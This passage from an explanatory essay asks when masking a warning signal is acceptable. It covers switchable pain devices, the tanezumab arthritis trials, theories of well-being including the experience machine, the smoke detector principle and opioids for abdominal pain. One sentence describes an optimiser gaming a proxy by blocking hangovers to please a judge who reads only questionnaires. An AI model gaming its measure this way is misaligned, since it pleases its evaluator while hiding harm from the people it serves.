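Raising the shock from 10 to 100 doesn't change the right-hand column, because the patient never feels it. Once a shock is worse than the bother of switching it off, making it stronger adds no protection. The patient in the example ends up 16 worse off, gaining 5 from the job but losing 21 to the switch and the full injury.

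Branwen generalizes from Brand's failure, arguing that pain "cannot and must not be overridden". People plan by estimating what their actions will bring, and these estimates are quick and flexible but sometimes wrong. Pain is a cruder check that comes from the state of the body. Branwen compares it to bankruptcy. A company can measure its success however it likes, but it will fail if it keeps losing money. Similarly, a person can have excellent reasons for running on a broken leg, but the leg will still hurt. If people could dismiss pain whenever a plan seemed good, the pain would be useless when the plan was mistaken.

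People override pain all the time. They have injections and go to the gym, and a trapped climber may even saw off a hand. Branwen accepts that a sufficiently good reason can outweigh pain, but the person still feels it, and if the expected reward never comes, the continuing pain pushes them to reconsider. A switch is different because it removes the pain altogether. Brand's patients could turn off the shocks, so they never had to decide whether the job was worth one.

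Other cases support the claim that a warning has to be unpleasant as well as noticeable. Some patients who take morphine after a pain has begun say that the pain is as strong as before but that they no longer mind it. Brand met an Indian woman who said much the same after a lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, cheerfully telling him that her pain was still agonising. So the sensation can be separate from the urge to do something about it, as it was for Tanya.

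But Brand's work in India counts against the strictest version of this reading. Patients there searched their hands for splinters without pain to force them, and they could have stopped at any time, yet the searches protected them. The most likely reason for the difference is that searching at a regular time interrupted nothing, whereas obeying the glove's warning meant stopping in the middle of something people wanted to finish. The searchers were also keen volunteers. A warning that people can switch off may work well enough when it is easy to obey, but fail when obeying it means giving up something they want now.

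The failed device is also only one project, and Branwen does not report how many patients took part or how often they ignored its signals. Some may have had good reason to ignore them. If the sensors often gave false alarms, sensible patients would have learned to disregard them, and the problem would have been the sensors rather than the switch. Real pain can also be a false alarm, and people with chronic pain suffer because they cannot switch it off, which medicine rightly tries to relieve.

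### A new painkiller for worn joints

Osteoarthritis gradually damages the cartilage and bone in a joint, with some inflammation. About 242 million people have it in a hip or knee, and the usual painkillers either give limited relief or have side effects that rule them out for many patients. In the 2000s drug companies began testing antibodies against nerve growth factor (NGF), a protein that makes pain-sensing nerves more sensitive. The best studied of these antibodies is tanezumab, from Pfizer and Eli Lilly.

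An arthritic joint produces extra nerve growth factor (NGF), which attaches to a receptor called TrkA on the nerve endings. This causes the nerve to move more TRPV1 channels, which respond to heat, to its surface. The nerve also makes more substance P and CGRP, two signalling molecules that widen blood vessels and draw in inflammatory cells. As a result, movements that used to be painless hurt. The drug tanezumab binds to NGF and keeps it from reaching the receptor, so the nerves become less sensitive.

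Antibodies also last a long time in the body. Sánchez-Robles, Girón and colleagues (2021), in *Monoclonal Antibodies for Chronic Pain Treatment*, count this as an advantage because patients need a dose only every month or every few months. But a patient who regrets the treatment can't regain full sensitivity the same day by skipping a dose, as they might with a tablet.

Tanezumab does relieve pain. Ghouri and Conaghan (2020), in *Prospects for Therapies in Osteoarthritis*, cite a pooled analysis of ten randomised trials with 7,665 patients, in which it reduced pain and improved movement more than placebo or other drugs did. They also describe a trial in 696 people whom standard painkillers had not helped or had made ill. Thomas Schnitzer and colleagues published its full results in 2019. Over 16 weeks, average pain on a scale from 0 to 10 fell from 7.1 to 3.6 in patients given two injections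 of 2.5 mg, from 7.3 to 3.6 in those given 2.5 mg and then 5 mg, and from 7.3 to 4.4 in those given placebo. Most of the improvement also occurred with placebo, and the drug added about 0.6 to 0.7 of a point.

Early trials tested higher doses, and some patients' joints deteriorated very fast. Doctors call this rapidly progressive osteoarthritis. Within a year the space in the joint narrows, the bone beneath the cartilage collapses, and the patient needs a new joint. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted trials of these drugs between 2010 and 2015, at first because of the joint damage and later also because the drugs might affect the sympathetic nerves. Later trials did not confirm the effect on the nerves.

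*Update on novel pharmacological therapies for osteoarthritis* (Ghouri and Conaghan, 2019) puts the rate of this complication at 1% of patients who received tanezumab. The risk rose with the dose, so later osteoarthritis trials used no more than 5 mg. It also seemed to rise when patients took tanezumab with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), such as ibuprofen or naproxen.

The largest of the later trials compared tanezumab with NSAIDs in 2,996 people with osteoarthritis of the hip or knee. Marc Hochberg and colleagues published its safety results in 2021. They counted serious joint events, most of which were rapidly progressive osteoarthritis. The rates below are per 1,000 patient-years, the number expected if 1,000 patients took part for a year.

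| | NSAID | Tanezumab 2.5 mg | Tanezumab 5 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at 16 weeks, against NSAID | – | No significant difference | Lower |
| Pain at 56 weeks, against NSAID | – | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Serious joint events per 1,000 patient-years | 14.8 | 38.3 | 71.5 |

Patients on the higher dose had joint events at nearly five times the rate of patients on NSAIDs, and after a year their pain relief was no longer clearly better. Even at 16 weeks, patients on 5 mg did not rate their arthritis overall as significantly better than patients on NSAIDs did.

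In March 2021 the FDA's outside advisers voted 19 to 1 that Pfizer and Lilly's plan for managing the risk would not make the drug's benefits outweigh its harms. The European Medicines Agency's committee recommended against approval in September, and the companies ended the programme in October.

### Why did the joints collapse?

One explanation, suggested by Brand's patients, is that tanezumab masks joint damage and so increases the load on the joint. People whose knees hurt less may walk further and stop limping, even though the joint is already failing. A competing explanation is that the drug harms joints directly. Becker and colleagues point out that blood vessels in the bone beneath the cartilage make NGF, close to nerve fibres that carry its receptor. Those nerves help to control blood flow, and mice without the receptor form less bone. Blocking NGF could therefore weaken the bone even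 in a patient who stayed in bed.

Becker and colleagues lean towards an unexpected biological pathway because lower doses caused fewer cases. But lower doses also relieved less pain, as they acknowledge, so the loading explanation would also predict fewer cases at lower doses, and the dose effect is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

The placebo group in Schnitzer's trial is more informative. Its members reported that their pain fell by almost 3 points, most of the fall seen with tanezumab, yet none of them developed rapidly progressive osteoarthritis, while six patients on tanezumab did. If feeling better were enough to make people damage their joints, the placebo group should have had some cases too. But the numbers are small, and the lower scores after placebo may partly reflect how people fill in forms, or that they joined the trial during a bad spell. Their joints might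 still have hurt as much as before under too much weight.

The NSAID results also fit poorly with a simple loading explanation. Adding an NSAID to tanezumab did not relieve significantly more pain than tanezumab alone, but it seemed to increase joint damage. If the damage came only from lost pain, adding the NSAID should have had little effect on it. Similarly, patients on tanezumab and patients on NSAIDs reported about the same pain after 56 weeks, but the tanezumab groups had far more joint events.

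The loading explanation could still be right, because equal pain scores do not show that two groups used their joints equally. Suppose a woman can walk one kilometre before her knee hurts at 4 out of 10, and three kilometres with tanezumab. If she now walks three, she will still report a 4, but her knee will have carried three times the load. To test the explanation, researchers would have to scan patients' joints and either measure how much the patients walked and how they moved, or randomly assign some of them to limit their activity.

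People with congenital insensitivity to pain show that a lack of pain can ruin joints without any drug, as Miss C.'s surgeon believed. But Miss C. felt no pain at all and her joints still took many years to wear out, whereas the patients in the trials kept about half their pain and some lost a joint within a year. That speed makes a direct effect of the drug more plausible, or perhaps a combination in which the drug weakens the bone and extra walking then breaks it.

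The evidence from dogs is also inconclusive. European regulators approved Librela, an anti-NGF antibody, for dogs with painful arthritis, and in 2023 Becker and colleagues knew of no cases of rapid joint destruction among them. In 2025, however, Mike Farrell and colleagues reported that an expert panel had reviewed 19 suspected cases and strongly suspected that the drug had accelerated the joint destruction. Those cases came from side-effect reports rather than a randomised trial, and a dog in less pain may also run more.

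Researchers still cannot predict from scans, blood tests or medical histories which patients are at risk. Whichever explanation is right, a pain score alone could not have revealed the problem. If the loading explanation is correct, the score improved because patients had lost a warning they needed. If the drug harmed the bone directly, it also dulled the pain that might have revealed the damage.

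Osteoarthritis research has also found the reverse, repair without pain relief. Sprifermin is a growth factor injected into the knee to grow cartilage. In a trial with 549 patients, the highest dose thickened the cartilage over two years, but patients felt no better than those on placebo. Damage explains only a small part of the pain in an arthritic joint, so a treatment can repair some of it without patients noticing. Or the benefit may take longer to feel. After three years, patients who had started with more pain and narrower joints reported more relief on the highest dose than on placebo, but the researchers picked out that group only after the trial had begun to produce results.

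## Is a cost that no one feels still a cost?

For patients who felt no better, sprifermin did some good only if thicker cartilage is worth having when the joint feels the same. Similarly, a hangover pill that lets the liver scar seems worse than one that protects it, but if the scars never cause trouble, it is hard to say what the drinker has lost.

The answer depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the standard theories into three kinds. According to hedonism, only pleasure is good for us in itself and only pain is bad, so the best life has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. A woman who wants a faithful husband does not get what she wants merely by believing he is faithful.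 According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than enjoyment or desire.

### A drinker who never feels the damage

Suppose a man drinks heavily for thirty years and takes a pill that prevents his hangovers but does nothing for his liver. His liver slowly scars, but he never feels it or learns of it. At 68, before the scarring makes him ill, a falling tree kills him. Would his life have gone better if his liver had been healthy and his experiences exactly the same?

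A hedonist has to say no, because the two lives contain the same pleasures and pains.

A desire theorist would ask what the man wanted. Most people want a healthy liver so they won't fall ill or die early. If that was his only reason, he got what he wanted, since his liver neither made him ill nor killed him. But he might also have wanted a sound body for its own sake, out of pride or religious duty. In that case the scars frustrated his desire, even though he died believing his liver was fine.

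For an objective list theorist, the answer depends on whether health is on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that health might be part of well-being. It also describes perfectionism, which counts whatever perfects human nature as part of well-being, and that could include a healthy body. But if health means only that the organs work, a liver that worked until the man died was healthy enough. Some philosophers hold a hybrid view, on which the goods on the list benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. On that view, a healthier liver would have added nothing to the man's life if he never thought about his liver.

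So even if we reject hedonism, the scars are a cost only if he wanted a healthy liver for its own sake, or if bodily health is good for people regardless of its effects.

Small changes to the story bring the theories closer together.

| What the damage does | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that anyone ever feels | No cost | A cost if he wanted a sound liver for its own sake | A cost if bodily health is on the list |
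| Shortens his life | A cost if the lost years would have been pleasant overall | A cost if he wanted to live longer or had plans | A cost, because he has less time for friendship and the rest |
| Causes him pain later | A cost | A cost, since he wants to avoid pain | A cost if the list counts pain as bad |
| Makes someone else suffer | A cost to them | A cost to them, and to him if he wanted to spare them | A cost to them |
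| Nothing, but he would have wanted to know | No cost | A cost if he really had that desire | A cost if knowledge is on the list |

The drinker's liver damage can make someone else suffer even if the tree still kills him at 68. Suppose he had registered as an organ donor and the surgeons reject his liver because it is scarred. A patient who would have received it stays ill. On a hedonist view, the patient is worse off even though the drinker is not, and a survey of drinkers would never record the patient's suffering.

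The desire to know poses a difficulty for desire theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a young man brought up in a monastery who chooses to stay because he has no idea what life outside would be like. Because of cases like his, some philosophers count the desires people would have if they knew all the facts. However, the encyclopedia argues that satisfying a desire benefits people only if they actually have it. On that view, a drinker who never thought of a liver scan had no unmet desire for one, even if he would have asked for it had the idea occurred to him. But if he had a general wish to know about anything seriously wrong with his body, his ignorance frustrated that wish.

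Hedonism gives the least comfortable answer here. If the news would only have frightened him, he was better off not knowing.

### Adding up a whole life

Even a hedonist who accepts that answer has reason not to mask everything, because hedonists count a whole lifetime of experience, including what comes after the drinking. Daily Philosophy's *Simulating Pleasure* argues that someone who wants the most pleasure over a lifetime would avoid heroin, because addiction brings less and less pleasure and more and more trouble.

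Suppose the pill leads a man to drink more, and the extra drinking and milder hangovers together make each of his next thirty years better by 1 unit of pleasure (the numbers are invented). The extra damage then kills him painlessly four years early, and each of those years would have been worth 10 units. He gains 30 units and loses 40, so the pill leaves him with less pleasure than he would have had without it, even though he would have praised it throughout those thirty years.

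When he starts taking the pill, he can't know whether the damage will kill him. If the chance is *p*, his expected loss is 40*p*, and the pill is worth taking only if *p* is below three in four. A different pill that stopped his hangovers equally well and also protected his liver would be better whenever *p* is above zero. The man under the tree turned out not to need that protection, but nobody could have known this in advance.

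The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that pleasure is the good, writes in *Principal Doctrines* about people who live for drink and other indulgences. He says "we should never have any fault to find with such persons" if their pleasures freed them from the fear of death, pain and the heavens, and taught them to limit their desires. He also says that the things which produce certain pleasures bring annoyances many times greater. Even a perfect hangover pill might not meet his conditions for finding no fault. If it led people to drink more, it would fail to teach them to limit their desires, and a drinker who woke without a headache but worried about his liver would still be afraid.

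Epicurus would not have minded the four lost years, though. He held that death is nothing to us, because what has no feeling can't matter to us. He also thought that pleasure reaches its limit once pain has gone, and after that can only vary, so a limited time affords as much pleasure as an unlimited one. Anyone who thinks another four years of good dinners with friends would be worth having must disagree. A modern hedonist who adds up pleasure over time can object to damage that shortens life painlessly, but only by rejecting this part of Epicurus's view.

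### Can people be harmed by what they never experience?

Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that dying is bad because of the life it takes away, even though the dead don't suffer. He therefore has to answer the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If that were true, a man whose friends betrayed him and laughed at him behind his back would have suffered no misfortune as long as he never found out.

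Nagel thinks people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because they think it is bad to be betrayed, since their unhappiness would make little sense otherwise. A hedonist might reply that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they discover it, which Nagel thinks gets the explanation backwards. He also imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental state of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his remaining wants and he doesn't mind his condition, yet most people would think that something terrible had happened to him. We can see what only by comparing him with the man he was and could still have been.

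Nagel names damage among the ills that we can often recognise only by knowing a person's history, but his argument gives weaker support than this suggests for saying that the drinker was harmed. The brain injury deprived the man of nearly everything he could have done with his life. The drinker lost some years he might have had to his scars, but the tree would have taken those years anyway. If harm lies in the contrast with what could have happened, it matters which alternatives count as real possibilities, and Nagel admits that his account still needs a limit on them. His argument is much stronger for the drinker whose liver kills him early, but in that case a hedonist who totals experience already agrees that he has lost something.

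Many people don't share Nagel's intuition. *Death Notes for December 1*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, says that most of the students agreed with Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, that nothing can be bad for people unless they experience it. People's views may also be unsettled. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, remarks that people without philosophical training answer this general question confidently, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind someone's back. This is his impression, not a survey result.

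Hedonists can also explain why unfelt betrayal seems bad even if it isn't. Friends who mock a man in private often end up treating him badly in public, so someone who minds the mockery itself is better protected than someone who waits for the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this sort of reply as the hedonist's best. People also get more pleasure from reading or playing games if they value these activities for their own sake, so hedonists can recommend caring about things other than pleasure.

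The same explanation fits the liver. Scarred livers usually make people ill, and a reader told that this one never will may still dislike it out of habit. A hedonist can therefore explain the intuition, but this is not evidence for hedonism, since people would have the same intuition if health did matter in itself.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick (1974) proposed a more extreme case in *The Experience Machine*. He asked whether a person should plug in for life to a machine that stimulates the brain to give any experience they desire. They would seem to themselves to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached. The machine masks every signal of a cost, because nothing they felt could reveal the state of their real life. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and be a certain kind of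 person, as well as have the experiences.

Most people say they would refuse to plug into the experience machine. When Weijers put the case to 79 students, 84% chose reality. Many philosophers have treated such refusals as a decisive refutation of hedonism, but not all refusals bear on hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused in this study rejected some part of the story, as people do when they worry that the machine will break down even though the story rules that out.

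Another possible explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He told students to imagine that they had been living in a machine and asked whether they would leave. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% said they would stay. Half said they would stay when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the original machine.

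But as Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reversing the story doesn't remove the bias, because the machine is now the life people are used to. A third group of De Brigard's students were told nothing about their real lives, and just over half would have left the machine anyway. If they had cared only about pleasure and familiarity, they would have had little reason to leave. The groups were small, with 24 students in the prison version, so the exact percentages mean little.

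Weijers tried to design a case in which neither life was more familiar than the other. In his story, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55% of 82 students said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Weijers concluded that the case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience counts.

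Rowland objects that Boris's machine life is far more enjoyable than his real one. People can believe that contact with reality is good for Boris and still think so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

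That result is weaker support for Nozick than it looks, because choosing reality didn't require giving up any happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem. Someone almost certain that hedonism is true should still pick reality when both lives are equally happy, in case reality matters. The survey also offered no option to call the two lives equal, although Rowland reports that only one of the 73 said in their written explanation that the choice made no difference.

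The same reasoning applies to the two hangover pills. If they work equally well and cost the same, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose the one that protects the liver, even if they knew that the liver would never cause trouble. Rowland's result doesn't show how much people would give up for that protection. A survey could measure this by making the protective pill more expensive or less effective against headaches until people switched to the other one.

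### Being misled about the damage

When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with an "experience pill", the share of people who would accept rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing the two, because the pill changes how people feel but leaves them able to perceive the real world. That difference matters for masking, since a hangover pill works the same way. People may reject the machine partly because it would give them false beliefs. But a pill is also more familiar than the machine, so the survey can't show how much of the rise comes from avoiding false beliefs.

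A masked cost can be objectionable because the damage remains or because someone has misled the person affected. Either can happen without the other. If a pill's label says that it stops headaches but does not protect the liver, the pill misleads nobody, though the damage remains. A pub owner who secretly put a liver-protecting drug in the beer would be deceiving every customer, even if the drug prevented all the damage.

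In Shelly Kagan's story of a deceived businessman, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. They are deceiving him for their own gain, and he never finds out. Most people think that he would have been better off with the same experiences and real love. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer compare a real life with a life in the experience machine that feels exactly the same. They argue that moral judgements bias people towards the real life, because only that life contributes to the world. Moral judgements could also affect reactions to the businessman, since people may be condemning the deception, which doesn't show that it made his life worse for him.

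A hedonist can believe that the lies did not make the businessman's life worse and still hold that it is wrong to lie to people for profit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Epicurus offered a more selfish reason for honesty. He thought that injustice is bad only because wrongdoers fear exposure, and that they can never be sure of escaping detection, even after escaping it ten thousand times. By this argument, the maker of a mislabelled pill has a reason to worry, but only for the maker's own peace of mind, regardless of what happened to the customers.

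Informed consent removes most of the complaint about deception. If the drinker reads an accurate label, understands it and takes the pill anyway, nobody has lied to him and he has no false belief about what it does. An objective list theorist who values autonomy might even see some good in his informed choice. But his consent doesn't reduce the damage to his liver, so any objection to that damage still stands.

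Consent to masking a signal is less complete when the signal would have provided new information. A woman with a worn knee might accept a strong painkiller after learning that it damages joints in 1% of patients. If she is one of them, a year later the pain that could have been a warning may be too faint to notice. Nobody deceived her about the average risk, but she consented to losing the warning only if someone had also explained that the drug could hide it.

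People can also consent to false beliefs. In Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine, those who enter don't remember doing so. They choose with full information and then spend their lives mistaken about almost everything. It is hard to say that anyone has wronged them, but an objective list theorist who values knowledge would think they had lost a great deal. Consent can therefore excuse the deceiver without making up for what the deceived person loses. People also can't consent on behalf of others, such as the patient who needed the drinker's liver.

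### How much of the distinction each theory needs

The difference between masking and removal matters most to objective list theorists who count bodily health as a good, because they consider damage to the body a loss even if nobody ever suffers from it. It matters to desire theorists to the extent that people want healthy bodies or want to know what is happening to them. To hedonists, the damage matters only if it affects someone's experience.

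In practice, a hedonist needs the distinction almost as much as the others do. A hedonist judges a pill by the pleasure and pain in the whole lives of everyone it affects, which no one can observe when choosing the pill. A morning-after questionnaire covers only a few hours of one person's life, and a scan that shows scarring can reveal more about the years ahead than a hundred such questionnaires. If a hedonist judge reads only the questionnaires, an optimiser that blocks the hangover to please the judge is still gaming a proxy, because the judge also cares about those later years.

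A hedonist can ignore damage only with good reason to think it will never affect anyone's experience. For the man under the tree, that became clear only after he died, but sometimes it is clear in advance. If a woman has three weeks to live and a painkiller would damage her liver over several years, that damage gives a hedonist no reason to withhold it. Few people who value health for its own sake would think her liver mattered more than her relief.

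## When is it right to silence the signal?

A painkiller that damages the liver over several years is easy to justify for a woman with three weeks to live. Most people who want relief will live long enough to suffer from damage they fail to notice, so for them the choice depends on how useful the signal is.

Let *p* be the chance that the signal marks damage that someone can still act on, *L* the loss that acting would prevent, and *c* the suffering from leaving the signal on, in the same units as *L*. Silencing the signal leads to an average loss of *p* × *L*, so it is better to silence it when *c* is greater than *p* × *L*.

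Suppose a man's back hurts after a day of digging. The pain will do him 5 units of harm before it fades, but if it came from a serious illness, early treatment would prevent 200 units. The chance of such an illness might be 1%, or 10% if he also had a fever and unexplained weight loss. These numbers are invented. Another patient is dying of cancer, and her pain comes from an untreatable tumour.

| | *c* | *L* | *p* | *p* × *L* | Better choice |
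|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore back after digging | 5 | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | Silence it |
| Sore back with fever and weight loss | 5 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | Keep it |
| Pain from an untreatable tumour | 5 | 0 | Any | 0 | Silence it |

The break-even chance for the man with the sore back is 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%. The dying patient's result applies only to the pain from her tumour. If a blocked bladder caused her a new pain, a nurse could relieve the blockage with a catheter, so there would be harm to avert.

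*L* should include only losses that the signal would lead someone to prevent. If the man would ignore the pain in his back until he collapsed, it does him no good. A signal can also lose its value while the suffering continues. Once a doctor has examined him and ordered a scan, another week of pain adds to *c* but provides little new information.

### Why the body gives so many false alarms

Pain, fever, cough and anxiety are defences that usually do little harm compared with the harm they help to prevent. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Randolph Nesse (2005) argues that natural selection therefore favours bodies that produce them too readily. He calls this the smoke detector principle. Johnson (2013) gives the example of smoke alarms, which manufacturers make so sensitive that burnt toast can set them off, because missing a fire would be far worse than a false alarm.

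In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might come from a predator. Fleeing uses 300 kilocalories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 300,000. If fleeing protects the animal completely, it should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 300 ÷ 300,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 flights are false alarms, and the animal is still behaving as well as it can.

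That proportion applies only to noises that barely justify fleeing. Louder noises are more likely to come from predators, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all flights. With the same costs and a moderate overlap between dangerous and harmless noises, Nesse calculates that half of all flights are false alarms if the two kinds of noise are equally common, and 89% if only one noise in ten is dangerous. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses costs of 100 and 10,000 calories and concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, which is again true only when a response is barely justified. He had found no measurements of how well real bodies distinguish danger from harmless cues, so the numbers illustrate the argument and don't describe any actual animal.

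Blocking a defence is usually safe because most alarms are false, but that doesn't make it worthwhile. If a drug stopped the animal fleeing from 1,000 noises at the threshold, the animal would save 300,000 kilocalories and lose 300,000 in the one real attack. The drug would bring no net gain, even though it was harmless 999 times. Nesse (2004) writes in *What's Your Law?* that blocking brings a net benefit "only if we can anticipate when a normal response is likely to be essential".

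Doctors can often be right to silence a signal, because they may know that an infection is mild or that the body's other defences will protect the patient. People also want relief for reasons that play no part in natural selection. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, point out that selection favours reproduction, not freedom from pain. They extend the argument to mental pain, including the pain of exclusion from a group, so loneliness may also be a warning.

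Sometimes the defence is essential. Coughing clears the lungs after surgery, and a patient who takes codeine to suppress it can develop pneumonia. Nesse also warns against giving antidiarrhoeal drugs for infection with *Shigella*, a gut bacterium. But he reports that blocking fever prolongs chickenpox only slightly, and in 2005 he said that nobody knew how blocking it affects influenza. He criticises doctors who see a defence as the problem, but he also tells them not to withhold relief because of a theory.

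Many defences vary in strength, so a doctor can often reduce pain without eliminating it. In one of Nesse's models, a defence of strength *d* does 0.05*d* of harm itself and leaves 1 ÷ (*d* + 0.1) of harm from the threat. Total harm is lowest when *d* is about 4.4. A defence three units weaker than this adds about 0.31 to the total, while one three units stronger adds only about 0.06. A body that can't set the level exactly should therefore err towards too much pain, and a moderate dose of painkiller may remove mostly excess pain.

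### Morphine before the diagnosis

A patient with sudden, severe abdominal pain may need an urgent operation or none at all. Surgeons press on the abdomen to find out where it is tender and whether the muscles are rigid. For decades they withheld opioids such as morphine until they had decided whether to operate, because they feared that pain relief would hide these signs. Zachary Cope's widely read 1921 textbook promoted the practice.

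Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined eight randomised trials of opioids for acute abdominal pain, from searches up to 2009. Its review, *The use of analgesia for acute abdominal pain*, concludes that opioids do not increase the risk of errors in diagnosis or treatment. According to *Opiate Analgesia for Acute Abdominal Pain*, The NNT's summary of the review for doctors, the trials had 922 patients, and those on opioids rated their pain 2 points lower on a 10-point scale than those on placebo. In the table, a relative risk below 1 means fewer errors with opioids.

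| Error | Trials | Patients | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 6 | 786 | 0.86 | 0.57 to 1.29 |
| Wrong treatment decision | 3 | 488 | 0.77 | 0.23 to 2.54 |

These results are reassuring but imprecise. They are compatible with 29% more wrong diagnoses on opioids, or with two and a half times as many wrong treatment decisions. Four of the eight trials had a high risk of bias. Cochrane also claims in its headline that pain relief does not delay diagnosis, but the NNT notes that the trials did not report how long surgeons took to decide whether to operate.

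Payne and Neupane (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Opioid Analgesia in Acute Abdominal Presentations*, give error rates for three trials that compared morphine with placebo. Doctors misdiagnosed 36% of patients on morphine and 33% on placebo in the first trial, 14% and 15% in the second, and 20% and 22% in the third. In the second trial, with 153 patients analysed, accuracy with morphine could have been anywhere from 11 percentage points worse to 12 points better. Payne and Neupane conclude that the trials have not proved that opioids do no harm to diagnosis, but that doctors should not routinely delay pain relief for fear of misdiagnosis.

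*To Use or Not to Use Opioid Analgesia for Acute Abdominal Pain* (Gavriilidis, de'Angelis and Tobias, 2019), a larger pooled analysis of 12 trials with 1,314 patients, did not settle the matter. The odds of a wrong diagnosis were 21% lower with opioids, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and for morphine alone the odds were almost equal. The most favourable result came from a 1992 trial of 100 patients, which BestBETs' *Analgesia and assessment of abdominal pain* also lists. Doctors made 2 wrong diagnoses after the opioid papaveretum and 9 after saline, but Gavriilidis and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. They rated only two of the 12 trials at low risk of bias in every respect they assessed.

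The surgeons were partly right that opioids mask the signal. Woods's *Opioids for Acute Abdominal Pain* describes a 2006 review by Ranji and colleagues, which looked separately at the eight trials in which opioids had clearly relieved pain. In those trials, patients on opioids were more likely to lose the tenderness and rigidity that surgeons look for. Doctors did not make significantly more errors in managing these patients, although the trials were too small to rule out an increase.

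Doctors had other evidence. They knew that the patient had come in with severe pain, and many could order a scan. A standard CT scan detects 94% of appendicitis cases, according to a figure Woods cites. Pain relief may even make an examination easier. In a Nigerian trial, Agodirin, Oguntola and colleagues gave 46 patients the opioid tramadol and 49 a placebo (*Preoperative pain treatment in acute abdomen in Osogbo, Nigeria*, 2013). According to Payne and Neupane, doctors then changed their provisional diagnosis for ten patients on tramadol and two on placebo. Eight of the ten changes in the tramadol group brought the diagnosis closer to the final one.

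Cope's advice may have been sound in 1921. Doctors then often gave 30 or 60 milligrams of morphine, while most of the trials in the Cochrane review used 5 to 15. The NNT's *Opiates Given During the Evaluation of Abdominal Pain* suggests the older doses may have been enough to make the examination useless. Cope's colleagues also had no CT scanners. The trials recruited people who had already reached a hospital. A strong painkiller taken at home could be more dangerous, because someone whose pain had gone might never seek help.

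### When the pain is the illness

The balance is different for chronic pain that no longer tracks an injury. Nesse and Schulkin describe how such pain might develop. Injured tissue becomes more sensitive, which encourages people to keep it still while it heals. Repeated injury can also lower the pain threshold, which gives extra protection to someone who lives in a dangerous place. But a lower threshold leads to more pain, which may lower the threshold again. Nesse and Schulkin speculate that the body has ways of stopping this loop, and that chronic pain may develop when these fail.

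For a patient in this state, *p* is close to zero. As with a headache not caused by an injury, relieving the pain removes the cost.

But the relief has to last. Nesse and Schulkin cite a study in which repeated doses of opioids prolonged rats' pain after surgery. A drug that did this in people would reduce pain at first but make it last longer. Preventing panic attacks may have the opposite effect, since attacks make further attacks more likely. Nesse suggests that a drug that prevents them may also help raise the threshold for the next one, so its benefit could outlast the dose.

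Patients with chronic pain can still break an ankle. Even if *p* is near zero for back pain they have had for ten years, it may be high for a new pain somewhere else, and a drug that dulls all pain would hide both.

### Conditions for acceptable masking

Masking a signal that may still indicate damage is easier to defend if someone has checked for the damage another way. Suppose the man with back pain and a fever has a scan that detects 95% of serious illnesses and never gives a false positive. If the scan is clear, his chance of serious illness falls from 10% to about 0.6%. That makes *p* × *L* about 1.1, less than the 5 units of pain, so he can take the painkiller.

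He also needs to know that the drug may hide a warning, so that he can watch for other symptoms. Anyone who examines him later needs to know too. Woods warns that if a clinic gives a patient an opioid before sending them to hospital, the hospital staff may underestimate how urgent the case is. Anti-inflammatory drugs can similarly bring down a fever before a doctor has seen it. Woods recommends that the clinic tell the hospital directly and record what it gave.

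The signal should also be able to return. Morphine wears off within hours, so if doctors have missed a burst appendix, the patient's pain will probably return and give them another chance to catch it. People born unable to feel pain don't get this later warning.

Finally, silencing the signal should not increase exposure to the harm. In the drinks example, the pill doubled the drinker's intake and became a net loss once the unfelt harm exceeded 6 units per drink.

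| Condition | Morphine in hospital | Tanezumab for a worn knee | Pill that only masks hangovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has checked for damage | Yes, with an examination and often a scan | Partly, but scans can't predict whose joint will fail | Only if the drinker has liver tests |
| The person knows what the drug may hide | If staff explain it | If the doctor explains it | If the label is clear |
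| The signal can return | Within hours | After weeks or months | After an evening without the pill |
| Exposure does not rise | Yes, the patient is in bed | Uncertain | Uncertain |

These conditions should apply more strictly when there is more to lose. The dying patient has little to lose by masking the pain of her tumour, so she doesn't need a scan before she gets morphine.

### Can people judge their own risk?

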